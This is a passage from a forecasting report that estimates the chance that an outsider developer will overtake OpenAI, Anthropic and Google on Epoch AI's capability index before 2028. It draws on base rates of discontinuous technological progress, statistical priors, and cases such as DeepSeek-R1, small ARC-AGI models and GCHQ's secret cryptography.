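
The model is called a random-effects model because it treats each benchmark's own coefficients as draws from a shared distribution. Estimates for a benchmark with only three or four records can then use data from all the others.

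Erdil and Sevilla's fitted averages are about −1.5 for α and −0.57 for β. With those values, a typical first improvement lowers a 20 per cent error rate to about 17 per cent. A typical eighth improvement is less than a third as large and would lower the same 20 per cent rate only to 19 per cent.

Jumps depend on the chance term. Its standard deviation is around 1 on a logarithmic scale, so an improvement two standard deviations above the median is e², or about 7.4, times the typical size. An improvement that large would cut the 20 per cent error rate to about 5 per cent in one step. Roughly 2 per cent of the model's actual errors were that large. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that improvements ten times the recent size happen about once in 50 records, and that sudden large improvements are unlikely but cannot be ruled out. But their calculation uses a factor of 7.4, so a tenfold jump should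 be somewhat rarer.

Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by hiding the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and forecasting it. The average error was 10.6 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for a forecast of no improvement. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, so the data are too limited to show exactly how returns diminish. The model cannot represent a lasting change of pace. Erdil and Sevilla saw a few such changes in the speedrunning records and left them to later work.

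The data stop before most of today's AI industry existed. For the years after that, the broadest review is by Google DeepMind researchers: Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cite studies up to 2024 that mostly found broad test scores predictable. In one, forecasts of such scores for models with ten times the computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. In another, researchers predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point from runs that used a twentieth of the computing power. Single tasks were less regular, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step. Their two examples, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models, both came with around ten times more training computation, or more.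 (An error of 20 points is enough to hide a fairly large jump, so "predictable" is a generous word for the first result.)

Erdil and Sevilla also saw no sign that benchmarks were near their limits. But new models now get nearly everything right on many older tests, so those tests can no longer show a jump. The ECI avoids this problem by adding harder tests. On AI Impacts' scale, the record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 was three or four months ahead of the earlier trend.

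Stockfish, a free chess program, shows how a model fitted to smooth progress can miss a jump. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and its efficiency jumped. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) measured efficiency by how much less computation a version needs to play as well as an older one. By this measure, gaining 100 chess rating points counts as roughly doubling efficiency, and efficiency grew by an average of 55 per cent a year between 2013 and 2024. AI Impacts' chess data end in 2018, but its threshold of ten years' progress might not have caught this jump anyway, because ten years at 55 per cent a year would be an eightyfold gain.

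Erdil and colleagues used a model that allows for occasional large jumps, but jumps like the one in 2020 were still rather uncommon in its simulated histories. They also had to include 2020 in the data used to fit the model. Without it, the fitted model came close to a normal distribution, in which big jumps practically never happen. A forecaster in 2019, looking at years of steady gains, would have reached the same conclusion.

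### Why a large field might move smoothly

Shah and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect few jumps. When thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into improving one thing, the work splits into many subproblems. Some are complements, which are all required for progress, so a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Others are substitutes, so total progress is the sum of many contributions whose ups and downs partly cancel out. Researchers also tend to solve the easy problems first, which makes a single huge insight harder to find later.

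How far large and small contributions cancel out depends on how independent they are. Suppose 25 lines of research each add one point a year on average, with a standard deviation of one point. If they are independent, the total averages 25 points with a standard deviation of 5. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises to 12. Shah and colleagues say only that progress on substitutes is "at least partially decorrelated", and an idea that helps every line of research at once would make their progress more correlated.

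They allow that a big enough paradigm shift would create new subproblems and perhaps a different rate of progress, and that their argument would then no longer apply. A new training technique within the present paradigm could also beat the current baseline by a wide margin, though they think this unlikely. Many neolabs are trying to do one or the other, so the argument is weakest for the laboratories of most interest here. It better supports the claim that the twentieth company to train a large language model in the usual way will not suddenly pull far ahead.

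Shah and colleagues check their reasoning against history by citing AI Impacts, so the two sources should not count as independent evidence. Grace listed as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them. Measures of product performance showed few jumps, which fits the theory, but that result comes from six trends. DeepMind's safety plan also relies on progress being roughly continuous, which gives its researchers a reason to want the argument to be right.

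Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued for expecting abrupt change. Shah and colleagues list the five factors he named in 2008. Cascades are advances that open the way to further advances, and cycles are gains that can be reinvested to produce more gains. Insight is an idea that makes many problems easier at once, and recursion is AI improving the process that makes AI. The fifth factor is unknown unknowns. Yudkowsky also compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out below a critical mass and grows by itself above it. A graph of the reaction below critical mass would give little warning of what happens above it.

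DeepMind's researchers expect all five factors to matter. They argue that feedback loops speed up the inputs to AI, especially research effort, so progress could be very fast in calendar time but smooth relative to those inputs. Smoothness relative to inputs may be enough for planning how to test each new model, but it helps much less with forecasting what will happen by a given date. If a laboratory's unreleased models did most of its research, its progress could be exactly on trend for its inputs and still surprise everyone outside.

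AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews similar arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. One is that humans achieve far more than other apes despite having fairly similar brains, so a small step in AI might have an equally large effect. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at. It also argues that feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to take over. It was therefore not convinced that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, whose base rate of jumps it called "extremely low". AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years when it wrote that, and the finished study had 63 events.

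The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued against expecting abrupt jumps in technical progress. He reasoned that many people will work on anything obviously valuable, and that in fields with a lot of money most progress is gradual on most measures. Nuclear weapons were an exception for excellent physical reasons, but he thought nobody had given comparable reasons for AI. When Yudkowsky pointed to start-ups that succeed where large companies fail, Christiano answered that start-ups which make rapid, unpredictable technical progress are rare and account for a very small share of progress overall.

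He also said that a new approach that eventually wins is usually worse than the old one at first. In an important field, people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up, so an observer sees two smooth curves and can estimate when they will cross. A critic replied that good ideas can still change the slope of progress, and that extrapolation fails when they do. But the critic agreed that such an idea is unlikely to arrive in any particular year, and thought surprises much more likely over a decade. The two did not disagree much about a deadline thirteen and a half months away.

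Christiano made an exception in passing that is the most useful part of his answer for understanding hidden laboratories. He wrote that when something does seem to burst onto the scene, the usual cause is a big private project that has kept quiet for a while, so outsiders see a jump where insiders saw steady progress. His example was a project that puts in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. Safe Superintelligence, with about 50 staff, does that much work in five months. Christiano thought such projects were becoming rarer, but he wrote this before the rise of the neolabs, when he could still call deep learning useless for virtually all tasks.

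Another participant in the debate over Sempere's prior called the whole distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless, because specialists can nearly always find some number that rose smoothly beforehand. The participant asked whether progress in large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs. A forecaster has to count something, so this seems too strong as an objection to counting jumps, but it is a fair warning about what the counts measure. AI Impacts, like Erdil and Sevilla, worked from published records, so their results show how smooth progress was for someone who could see all of it.

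### From a rate per trend to a probability for 2027

To turn a rate per trend into a yearly probability, one needs to know how long the trends are. If the chance of at least one jump in N years is p, and the chance is the same every year, then the yearly chance is

$$q=1-(1-p)^{1/N}$$

The yearly chance of a jump implied by AI Impacts' 32 per cent depends on how many years of history the figure covers. Over 400 years it is 1 − 0.68^{1/400}, or about 0.10 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent over 100 years and 1.9 per cent over 20. AI Impacts calculated a yearly rate directly for each trend, and its average of 0.1 per cent corresponds to a history of nearly four centuries. Applying the 32 per cent to the short history of deep learning would therefore give a yearly chance many times too high.

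The assumption that the chance of a jump stays constant is also doubtful. Most of the jumps AI Impacts found came after 1800, though it has better data for that period. Jumps also tend to come when a trend's growth rate changes. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. So after one jump, a forecaster should expect more fast progress.

An alternative is to count records instead of years. Builders in ancient Egypt might wait a lifetime for a new tallest structure, while AI companies break records every few months. AI Impacts found that 1.4 per cent of new data points in a trend were large and robust jumps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ECI record falls six times between mid-November 2026 and the end of 2027. The chance that at least one of the six is such a jump is 1 − 0.986⁶, or about 8 per cent. The rest of the table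 uses the same period:

| Reference class | Rate | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All years of all AI Impacts trends, pooled | 0.02 per cent a year | 0.02 per cent |
| Average AI Impacts trend | 0.1 per cent a year | 0.11 per cent |
| AI Impacts trends that had at least one large, robust jump | 0.2 per cent a year | 0.22 per cent |
| Sempere's guess for AI | 30 per cent chance of being a field that jumps, then 2 per cent a year | 0.7 per cent |
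| New data points in AI Impacts trends | 1.4 per cent per record, six records | 8 per cent |
| Records on AI benchmarks, from Erdil and Sevilla | 1 in 50 per record, six records | 11 per cent |

The choice of reference class can change the estimate by a factor of about 500. Later adjustments for a laboratory's staff or chips are unlikely to matter as much, so a forecaster should write down the reference class before looking at the estimate it gives.

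AI Impacts warns that thousands of years of poor ancient data pull down the figure in the first row. The first five rows all concern the kind of jump AI Impacts studied, and a century of progress is an unsuitable standard for an index that gains well over ten points a year. The last row is the most relevant because it comes from AI and measures jumps against recent records. If a typical new record on the ECI were a gain of three points, a jump 7.4 times as large would be 22 points, or more than a year of progress. But Erdil and Sevilla mostly studied single tests, and the ECI combines 41, so a leap on one test moves it less, which argues for a probability below 11 per cent. A few per cent seems a reasonable starting point for a jump of that size on the ECI by the end of 2027, though the evidence barely distinguishes 2 per cent from 8.

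That estimate covers a jump by anyone. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google made the jump, an outsider would fall further behind. But an outsider who was already close could take the lead without a jump.

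## Who has produced the jumps in AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built all 26 models that set a record on Epoch AI's ECI between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A model counts here if it scored higher than every model released on an earlier date, so two models released on the same day can both count. The 26 models came out on 20 dates.

The exact count depends on the edition of the index. Epoch AI fits the scores of all models together, so old scores shift slightly when new results come in. Claude Opus 4.6 beats the previous record by 0.8 points in one edition but falls 0.1 points short in Epoch AI's later edition, and the count drops to 25. The record holder in July 2026 is uncertain for the same reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the index that month, but in the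 later edition Sol is more than a point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These revisions have moved records only among the three companies.

### The size of the steps

Most records were small improvements, with the top score typically rising by about two points from one record date to the next. Until September 2026 only two increases exceeded four points, and OpenAI made both in 2024. That September it released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which took the record from 130.0 to 136.6. The full o1 added six points in December. These were the first widely available reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

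According to Epoch AI, models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, OpenAI made about two years of progress in the six months after Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record. By AI Impacts' method, that is a discontinuity of roughly a year and a half, far below its ten-year threshold. It was still a large practical change. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The record has also risen faster since then, by about 14 points a year.

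Claude Fable 5.2's eight-point gain over Astra in November 2026 was probably a third large step. The step would be smaller if a Google model held the record in between, which is possible. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the separate Artificial Analysis index until Fable 5.2 passed it. The newsletter writer Zvi reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI, and that no open-weight model was yet in Fable's class. The autumn releases bring the count to at least 27 models on 21 dates, none from an outsider.

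The leading AI model changes often, which gives outsiders many chances to take first place but also keeps raising the score they must beat. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leading model after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

Some outsiders came close. These are among their best results in Epoch AI's later edition:

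| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Record at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 4.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 |

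Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was so close to the record that the gap means little. Its 90 per cent margin of error ran from 145.3 to 148.5, and the record holder's from 146.0 to 151.3. With a slightly different set of tests, the count of outsiders could have been one. The companies in the table are also mostly large or well known. The better model from Thinking Machines, one of the neolabs, was about twelve points behind the record in July 2026.

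An outsider could also take first place without having the best model, and the running question would still settle as Yes. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

### Estimating a chance from zero past cases

Outsiders set none of the 26 records, but the chance of an outsider setting one is above zero, because enough money or talent could make it happen. The usual way to estimate that chance is to start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its possible values, and update it with the 26 records.

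The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the start. After N records without an outsider, the chance that a leader also sets the next one is (N+1)/(N+2). This result is called Laplace's rule of succession. If a leader does set it, there are now N+1 records without an outsider, so the chance for the one after that is (N+2)/(N+3), and so on. The chance that leaders set all of the next n records is the product of these fractions, in which nearly everything cancels:

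$$\frac{N+1}{N+2}\times\frac{N+2}{N+3}\times\cdots\times\frac{N+n}{N+n+1}=\frac{N+1}{N+n+1}$$

The chance that an outsider sets at least one of them is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least one outsider})=\frac{n}{N+n+1}$$

If eight more models set records before 2028 (n = 8), on top of the 26 past records (N = 26), the probability is 8/35, or 23 per cent. Adding Fable 5.2 to the past records lowers it only to 22 per cent.

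The uniform prior is generous to outsiders, because before it meets any data it implies that they will set half of all records. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, also has an average of one half but puts more of its weight near 0 and 100 per cent. A run of zeros therefore lowers the estimate faster. For zero past cases, a good approximation is

$$P(\text{at least one outsider})\approx 1-\sqrt{\frac{N+\tfrac14}{N+n+\tfrac14}}$$

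which gives about 12 per cent for the same numbers. The data are identical, so the choice of prior accounts for the whole difference between 12 and 23 per cent. Statisticians have argued about this choice for a long time, and 26 zeros are too few to make it unimportant.

A forecaster who would rather not choose a prior can calculate how high an outsider's chance of setting each record could be without making the past look very unlikely. If that chance is p, the chance that outsiders set none of N records is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a p of roughly 3/N, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 26 records, the upper bound on p is about 11 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one outsider in the next eight records would be about 60 per cent. The absence of outsiders so far therefore cannot rule out even a fairly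 high probability for 2027.

### Why two releases from one company are not two trials

The calculation above treats the 26 records as independent, but some of them clearly are not. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and both beat the old record. Once OpenAI had built a model that good, it was unsurprising that a more powerful version also did well. If each version counts as a separate trial, a company can make outsiders look less likely to set a record by releasing more versions of its model.

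Counting release dates avoids the most obvious double counting, but the forecaster has to count future records by date too. If the past ratio of models to dates holds, eight record models would come out on about six dates. The chance is then 6/27, or 22 per cent, almost unchanged. However, the pace since o1-preview suggests about eight record dates by the end of 2027, which raises the estimate to 28 per cent.

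Another option is to count time. About 44 months passed between GPT-4's release and mid-November 2026, and about 13.5 months remain. If outsiders take the lead at an unknown constant rate, and we initially treat every rate as equally likely, the chance that one does so in the time left is 13.5/(44 + 13.5), or 23 per cent. This estimate does not depend on how many models the leaders release.

| What counts as one trial | Past trials | Trials by the end of 2027 | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
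|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record model | 26 | 8 | 23% | 12% |
| Record date, same eight models | 20 | 6 | 22% | 12% |
| Record date, at the recent pace | 20 | 8 | 28% | 15% |
| Month | 44 | 13.5 | 23% | 13% |

Release dates are not fully independent either. OpenAI had more money and chips than almost anyone on all of its record dates, so twenty dates may provide only as much information as far fewer independent trials. That would widen the range of possible answers.

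A single past success would also change the estimate a lot. If Grok 4 had scored one point higher, there would have been 27 records, one of them by an outsider, and a uniform prior would give a 40 per cent chance of another outsider record in the next eight. Such a large effect from one point is uncomfortable because the margin of error was larger than that.

All of these figures are starting points and don't reflect how far behind the outsiders are now. In 2024 and 2025 the best outsiders came within a point of the record. In the first eight months of 2026 they were mostly four to six points behind, and Fable 5.2 has since raised the record a long way. This wider gap is a reason to prefer the lower figures in the table.

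### DeepSeek-R1 and the market

DeepSeek is the usual example of an outsider that surprised everyone. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the company in Hangzhou in 2023. It released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value in a day.

DeepSeek had published most of what it needed before then. Its paper *DeepSeekMath*, from February 2024, introduced the form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the company later used for R1. In May it released DeepSeek-V2, whose design reduced the memory needed to run it, and set prices so low that Chinese competitors had to cut theirs. On 20 November it put a preview of its reasoning model online and said it matched o1-preview on some mathematics tests. On 26 December it released V3, the general model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical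 report.

In that report, DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. That number later alarmed investors. DeepSeek said explicitly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many later accounts treated it as the cost of the whole project.

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1, published the training method, and charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text) when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek trained one experimental version, R1-Zero, to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked examples.

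Nvidia's market value fell by about $590 billion on 27 January, after DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. No company had ever lost so much in one day. Investors apparently feared that if good models were this cheap to train, the leading laboratories would buy fewer chips. Nvidia's shares were back at a record high by late June.

People disagreed immediately about whether R1 was a breakthrough. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 fit the expected decline in costs. He wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older for much less money, though not nearly as little as people claimed. He considered R1 less innovative than V3, which he thought should have attracted attention a month earlier. Amodei runs a competitor and argued in the same essay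 for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons both to play down the achievement and to stress the threat.

The test scores mostly support him, although the size of the gap depends on the index. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that V3 was level with Claude 3 Opus, a model almost ten months older. The gap was much shorter on the ECI, where V3 scored 133.1, higher than any model released before o1-preview, which came out three and a half months before V3. R1 beat o1-preview and scored three points below o1, which was then five weeks old. R1 was not a breakthrough by this report's definitions, because it did not raise the top score above its trend. The unexpected part was how quickly another company had reproduced a new method and given it away.

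R1 was a large surprise to investors, judging by the share price, which is a sort of recorded forecast. But when the price moved, the cost figure had been public for a month and the model itself for a week. Someone who had read the V3 report and tried the November preview should have thought R1 quite likely.

So DeepSeek was overlooked rather than secret. Its ECI scores rose from 124.6 for V2 to 133.1 for V3 and 139.7 for R1, so anyone watching could have extended the trend. A programme that hides its work leaves no such trend, and its first public score could be almost anything. Secrecy also keeps competitors from copying a good idea, whereas any laboratory could study R1 the week it came out. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that outsiders can catch up fast, but it is little help in judging whether a secretive laboratory might be ahead.

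### Small teams on narrow tests

Small teams have achieved some striking scores on single benchmarks. The best-known recent cases are on ARC-AGI, a series of tests designed by the researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most of the puzzles are fairly easy for people but were very hard for language models for years.

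In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It had 27 million parameters (the numbers that a network learns), while leading language models have hundreds of billions or more. Sapient reported a score of 40.3 per cent on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini. Sapient credited the score to a design loosely inspired by the brain, in which one part plans slowly and another computes quickly.

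The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, checked the model on unpublished puzzles. The model scored 32 per cent on the first version of the test and 2 per cent on the harder second version. The foundation then removed parts of the model to see which mattered. An ordinary network of the same size did nearly as well as the brain-inspired design, while letting the model revise its answer repeatedly made a much larger difference. The model had also trained on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. The rules allow this, but it means that much of the model's skill was specific to those puzzles.

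Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, working alone at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, kept the idea of repeated revision from a larger earlier model and discarded most of the rest. Her Tiny Recursive Model, released in October 2025, had 7 million parameters. She reported scores of 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while the ARC Prize Foundation measured 40 and about 6 per cent. The model still outperformed its larger predecessor on the foundation's figures.

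Neither model led the field, as Grok 4 had already scored about 67 per cent on the first version in July 2025. Sapient's comparison looked dramatic partly because of which models Sapient included. These small networks also cannot write a sentence or a program, so they could not get results on the four or more benchmarks that Epoch AI requires for an ECI score.

A small team's good idea can still matter if someone with more resources adopts it. The result would then probably appear first in a model from one of the leaders, who can test a published idea at a larger scale within weeks. The general models have meanwhile moved on to the third version of ARC-AGI, which consists of small games with no instructions. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name scored 99.9 per cent. That score used extra software that OpenAI had designed, so the ARC Prize Foundation gives 62.7 per cent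 as the like-for-like figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Even so, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation calling Astra a "meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". On the ECI, which covers many tests, Astra beat the previous record by only two points.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The most surprising AI results of 2026 were probably in mathematics, and they came from the same three companies. OpenAI's unreleased model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof and hundreds of further manuscripts by early October. In September OpenAI also said that Astra had scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems.

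Anthropic followed in November, saying that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics and written out a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*. Zvi then reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Zvi also credits Anthropic with a proof that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and says that Google had also begun to produce proofs.

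These last reports come from a newsletter writer's summary, and mathematicians will need time to absorb the proofs. But what matters here is who produced the results, and it is fairly clear that none came from a neolab working alone.

The start-up Physical Superintelligence comes closest to being an exception. It published a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a step towards establishing the limits of quantum computers, on the same day that Anthropic released Fable 5.2. But the start-up said it had obtained the result by running an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own system, as Denar.mk also reported. A small company can therefore surprise people with a result while depending on one of the leaders for the model. Under the running question, the model would still count as Anthropic's.

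The hidden work that surprised people was done inside companies that everybody already watched. This is evidence that surprise advances are more likely to come from hidden work at the leading companies than from start-ups. The leaders have the computing power to make such advances and a public model to compare them with. It is weaker evidence about SSI, which has never said that it works on mathematics and might not announce a proof if it had one.

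Some surprises cannot yet be attributed to anyone. In early December 2026, American security agencies issued a statement about recent advances in cryptography, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to new encryption methods. Zvi thought the matter was serious but was waiting for clearer details. Whatever the advances turn out to be, they were not obviously predictable from a general capability score.

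### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Cryptography also offers one of the best examples of secret research that really was ahead of public work. For most of history, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. Anyone can encode a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the private key that decodes it. Most secure communication on the internet has relied on this idea.

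In the open literature, public-key cryptography is credited to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published the idea in 1976, and to Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who found a practical method in 1977. But James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had shown by 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the same method as Rivest, Shamir and Adleman in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson worked out a version of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997.

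Working in secret, GCHQ was about six years ahead of the rest of the world on the idea and three or four on the method. Nobody outside could have inferred this from the open literature. But the lead had little practical effect. Computers were slow, GCHQ hardly used the discovery, and academics and companies later built the public systems without its help. An AI laboratory that made an important discovery but lacked the chips to exploit it could end up in the same position.

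GCHQ also worked under different conditions from a neolab. In 1970 governments employed most of the world's serious cryptographers and very few academics worked on the subject, so a secret group could get ahead with little competition from open research. SSI's 50 people are competing with thousands of researchers at companies that have more computing power and keep many of their results private.

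Cases like this one are a poor guide to how often secret programmes get ahead of open research, because people remember the successes more than the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 200 secret programmes and four got ahead. People remember three of those four, and perhaps two spectacular failures. Someone reasoning from these five examples would conclude that secret programmes get ahead 60 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 2 per cent. The other 194 failures produced no story, and many left no public record.

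People also exaggerate the breakthroughs they remember. Many believe DeepSeek overtook OpenAI, although DeepSeek's R1 scored below OpenAI's o1 on the ECI. Headlines about tiny models beating giant ones also reached more people than the later checks of those claims.

Leads that are still secret cause an error in the other direction, because nobody can remember them. If half of all secret leads never became public, the example would have eight successes instead of four, and the estimated rate would double to 4 per cent, still far below 60 per cent.

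## Adjusting for computing power, staff, money and method

Judging by past records, outsiders as a group have a 12 to 28 per cent chance of taking first place on the ECI before 2028. About a dozen developers are plausible contenders: Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, and the six neolabs that FutureSearch follows. Splitting the lower figure equally would give each about 1 per cent. That is a usable starting point, but it needs adjusting for each developer, since Meta came within six points of the record in April 2026 while SSI has no public model. SSI's chance is probably the hardest of the twelve to adjust.

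### From an idea to first place

A laboratory with a new method has to get four things right. The method must work in small experiments (S), and it must still work at large scale (L). The laboratory must get enough chips and finish training in time (T). The finished model must then beat its rivals (B), which will have improved in the meantime. The chance of all four is

$$P(S)\times P(L\mid S)\times P(T\mid S,L)\times P(B\mid S,L,T)$$

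The public version of the running question adds a fifth factor, because Epoch AI must also have enough test results to score the model.

The conditions after the bars in the formula are easy to ignore. The last factor is the probability that SSI could beat Anthropic if SSI's new method had already worked at full scale and the training run had finished on time. A company in that position is much more formidable than the SSI that outsiders know today, a silent company with 50 staff.

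Suppose, for example, that one laboratory in ten has an excellent idea and an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the four steps. The other nine have a 20 per cent chance at each step, and outsiders cannot tell which laboratory is which. A laboratory picked at random then has a 26 per cent chance at any single step. Raising 26 per cent to the fourth power gives 0.5 per cent, but the true chance of passing all four steps is 0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.2⁴, or 4.2 per cent, about nine times as high.

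| Step | Chance for a random laboratory | Chance given success so far |
|---|---|---|
| Works at small scale | 26% | 26% |
| Works at large scale | 26% | 38% |
| Finishes in time | 26% | 58% |
| Beats its rivals | 26% | 73% |
| All four | 0.5% | 4.2% |

Each success makes it more likely that the laboratory is a good one, so its chances of later success should be higher than they seemed at the start.

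Caution makes the error worse. If the right probability at each of five steps is 60 per cent, the product is about 8 per cent. A forecaster who lowers each estimate to 50 per cent to be safe gets 3 per cent, even though each guess looks reasonable. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later criticised his own forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy.

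A list of steps also describes only one route. SSI could use its new chips to train a fairly conventional model, or a richer company could buy SSI and supply the missing computing power. Meta, which counts as an outsider here, tried to buy it in 2025, according to FutureSearch. The forecaster should add the chances of such routes to the product of the step probabilities. People rarely do this, so a forecast built from steps needs checking against one made another way.

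### Whether new methods need large computing power

People disagree most about the neolabs over the steps from small to large scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the usual case for scale, drawing on an essay by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. He observed that breakthroughs have come more often from simple methods that use a lot of computing power than from building human knowledge into the system. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments, so it should help them find ideas as well as use them.

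According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small Transformer (the design behind nearly all of today's language models), changed one modern component at a time, and measured how much computing power the model needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together improved it by less than a factor of ten.

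The researchers then trained models of different sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters, to see whether any of the gains grow with scale. Suppose that a model's avoidable error falls with computing power C as aC^{−α} under an old method and as bC^{−β} under a new one. The factor by which the new method reduces the computing power needed is then

$$\text{gain}(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

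If α and β are equal, the gain is the same for everybody. If β is larger, the gain keeps growing as budgets grow.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the network that most language researchers used before it, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing a budget between model size and training text, which DeepMind published in 2022, added a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to 3,360, and the two that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms.

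The researchers conclude that large developers have gained much more from new algorithms than small ones. They add that an idea of this kind can look modest in a small experiment, so a small laboratory might discard it. However, the large factors come from fitting curves to tiny models and extrapolating a very long way. The two changes still accounted for most of the total when the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent, but nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of 2023 to check the extrapolation.

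In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power it took to develop 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up what the experiments in each original paper used. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though testing them could take a lot of hardware.

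Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, most of the later work showing that an idea still worked at scale, and anything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a typical one in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for leading models in 2025.

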